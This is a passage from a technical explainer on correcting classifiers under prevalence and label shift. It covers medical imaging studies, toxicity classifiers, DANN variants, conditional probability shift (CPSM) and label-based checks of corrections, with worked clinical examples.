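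### Prevalence shift in medical imaging

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* shows how much the correction can help when only the frequencies change. The researchers trained networks for 30 medical tasks that used images such as X-rays, MRI and microscopy, with 1,200 to 121,583 images per task. They subsampled held-out images so that the most common class was 1 to 10 times as common as the rarest.

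Their correction has the same form as BCTS, but they fit it on source examples weighted by w(y), so that it calibrates the classifier directly for the target. Calibration error stayed close to zero at every level of imbalance, even when they gave the method slightly perturbed prevalences. Temperature scaling alone was not enough. The correction reduced the error rate by an average of 25% compared with no recalibration. Of 53 papers that used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

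A follow-up study, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), also covers 30 medical tasks and finds that the new prevalences can be estimated accurately and reliably from the data. But subsampling leaves the images within each class unchanged, so a clinic could expect the 25% reduction with the same scanners and kinds of patients. The 2023 paper explicitly excludes changes in scanners and in how a disease appears, and calls validation on data from the new clinic indispensable.

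### Classifiers built on language models

For text, the most direct evidence comes from the CivilComments dataset in *RLSbench*, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments. Reweighting raised average accuracy from 86.8% to 89.1%, and it added about 2 points for each of three other training methods. The target comments came from different online articles, which is a much milder change than from photographs to sketches.

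In Moreo's experiments with film and business reviews, described earlier, the texts changed but the class frequencies, by contrast, hardly did, and EM did worse than simply averaging the outputs of the language models. Together, the two studies suggest that for language-model classifiers too, the correction helps when the frequencies have changed more than the texts. The evidence that it helps in that case is thin, though, because it comes from only one toxicity dataset.

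### Allowing a limited change in appearance

Several weaker assumptions allow p(x|y) to change in limited ways. The simplest limits the size of the change, as with p(y|x) under concept shift. If the original test flags 31% of target patients, and its flagging rates for sick and healthy patients may each have moved by up to 5 percentage points, then between 23% and 37% of target patients are sick. Sampling error would widen this range.

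*Generalised label shift* requires only that a learned representation h(x) has the same distribution within each class in the source and target. The images can change in any way that h ignores, such as brightness. To identify the target class frequencies, we still need every target class to occur in the source, and the classes to have distinguishable distributions of h(x).

Such an h is hard to find. A popular method, DANN, trains a network so that a second network cannot distinguish source features from target features. This causes errors when the class frequencies differ. If 10% of the source and 30% of the target are sick, and the features have the same distribution in both, the classifier must predict "sick" equally often in both, so its error rates on the two add up to at least 20%. IW-DANN, which Tachet des Combes and colleagues proposed in 2020, avoids this by estimating class weights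 with BBSE during training and comparing the target with the reweighted source.

In *RLSbench*, the weights barely changed average accuracy on the image datasets, which was 70.9% for DANN and 70.8% for IW-DANN. For CDANN, a variant that also gives the second network the classifier's predictions, it was 71.4% without weights and 71.5% with them. All four beat reweighting an unadapted classifier, which gave 69.0%, but under the largest frequency changes the weighted methods often did worse than no adaptation. Training CDANN on balanced classes, using predicted labels to balance the target data, and then reweighting its outputs gave 72.3%. When the classes look very different, adapting the features matters far more than correcting the frequencies. On VisDA, balanced CDANN with reweighted outputs reached 75.3%, compared with 52.1% for reweighting alone.

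### Letting the shift depend on known features

Under *sparse joint shift*, the joint distribution of the class and a few features z, such as age, can change. The distribution of the remaining features given z and the class stays the same, so p(x|y, z) = q(x|y, z). If z is age, this is ordinary label shift within each age group.

This can explain a fall in sensitivity. Suppose that the medical test flags 90% of older sick patients, 50% of younger sick patients and 10% of healthy people of any age. In the source, three quarters of the sick are older, so the overall sensitivity is 80%. In the target, only a quarter are older, so it is 60%. If the target has equal numbers of older and younger patients, the test flags 22% of the older group and 28% of the younger one. Solving for each group separately gives

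older: (0.22 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.15

younger: (0.28 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.45

The average is the correct 30%, whereas the pooled calculation gave 21.4%. But with 1,000 target patients and known flagging rates, the standard error rises from 2.0 to 2.8 percentage points. The method also requires that we know which features to use and that the classifier can distinguish the classes within every group.

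Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, concentrate on the case where p(y|z) changes, which they call conditional probability shift. If only the mix of ages changes, a classifier that already uses age needs no correction. Otherwise, the Bayes correction applies with weights that depend on z:

q(y|x, z) ∝ p(y|x, z) · q(y|z) / p(y|z)

CPSM estimates q(y|z) with a version of EM. It corrects the classifier's outputs as usual, then replaces the averaging step with a logistic regression that predicts the corrected probabilities from z. This also works when z is continuous, if the regression has the right form.

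Plain label-shift correction can miss such a change. In an example from the paper, a disease affects 40% of older people and 20% of younger ones in the source, and 50% and 10% in the target. With equally large age groups, the overall frequency is 30% in both. If the medical test flags the usual 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy in each group, it flags 31% of patients in both the source and the target, so its confusion matrix shows no shift. But the correct probability for a flagged younger patient has fallen from 67% to 47%.

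Teisseyre and Mielniczuk tested CPSM on the records of 33,166 intensive-care patients. They resampled the records so that a disease was equally common in both age groups in the source but more common among patients over 60 in the target. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) for chronic lung disease with logistic regression. SEES is an earlier method for sparse joint shift.

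| Frequency in source | Frequency over 60 in target | No correction | EM | SEES | CPSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 0.510 | 0.567 | 0.517 | 0.608 |
| 5% | 75% | 0.508 | 0.626 | 0.608 | 0.796 |
| 10% | 60% | 0.528 | 0.622 | 0.697 | 0.720 |
| 20% | 70% | 0.573 | 0.627 | 0.784 | 0.743 |

CPSM beat EM in every row, and its lead was largest when the age groups differed most. But the resampling made CPSM's assumption true, and the researchers specified age as the feature that mattered. They leave open how to choose z from data and how well CPSM works when its assumption is slightly violated. CPSM was also slower, taking 91 seconds compared with 0.1 for EM.

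### What a few target labels can check

Labels from the target can reveal changes that no unlabelled check can detect, including those involving early-stage patients whose X-rays look healthy. Suppose a clinic wants to know whether the test's sensitivity is still 80%. It gives a random sample of patients a definitive diagnosis and counts how many of the sick ones the test missed. With 36 sick patients, it could reject the correction if the test missed 12 or more. It would then reject the correction 4% of the time if the sensitivity were still 80%, and 84% of the time if it had fallen to 60%. Finding 36 sick patients takes about 120 diagnoses when 30% of patients are sick, and about 360 when 10% are.

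Checking the corrected probabilities directly can take fewer labels. In the example with milder cases, most of the error is among unflagged patients, whose corrected probability is 5.7% although 16% of them are actually sick. The clinic could diagnose 55 unflagged patients and reject the correction if seven or more are sick. The chance of rejecting it is 4% if the corrected probability is right and 80% if the true share is 16%. The clinic should also diagnose some flagged patients, because a check on unflagged patients alone could miss a rise in false positives.
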